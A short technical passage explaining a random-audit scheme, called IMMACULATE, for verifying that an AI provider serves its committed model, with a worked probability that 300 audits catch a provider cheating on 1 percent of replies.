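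*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the cost by requiring proofs only for randomly chosen replies. The provider commits to its model in advance and sends a commitment to the calculations behind its word choices with each reply. It keeps about 1 KB of data per token in case of an audit. If a provider cheats on 1 percent of replies and every audit is reliable, the chance that 300 audits catch at least one false reply is

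1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

Random audits are useful against a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but they would probably miss one that falsifies a single refund conversation.
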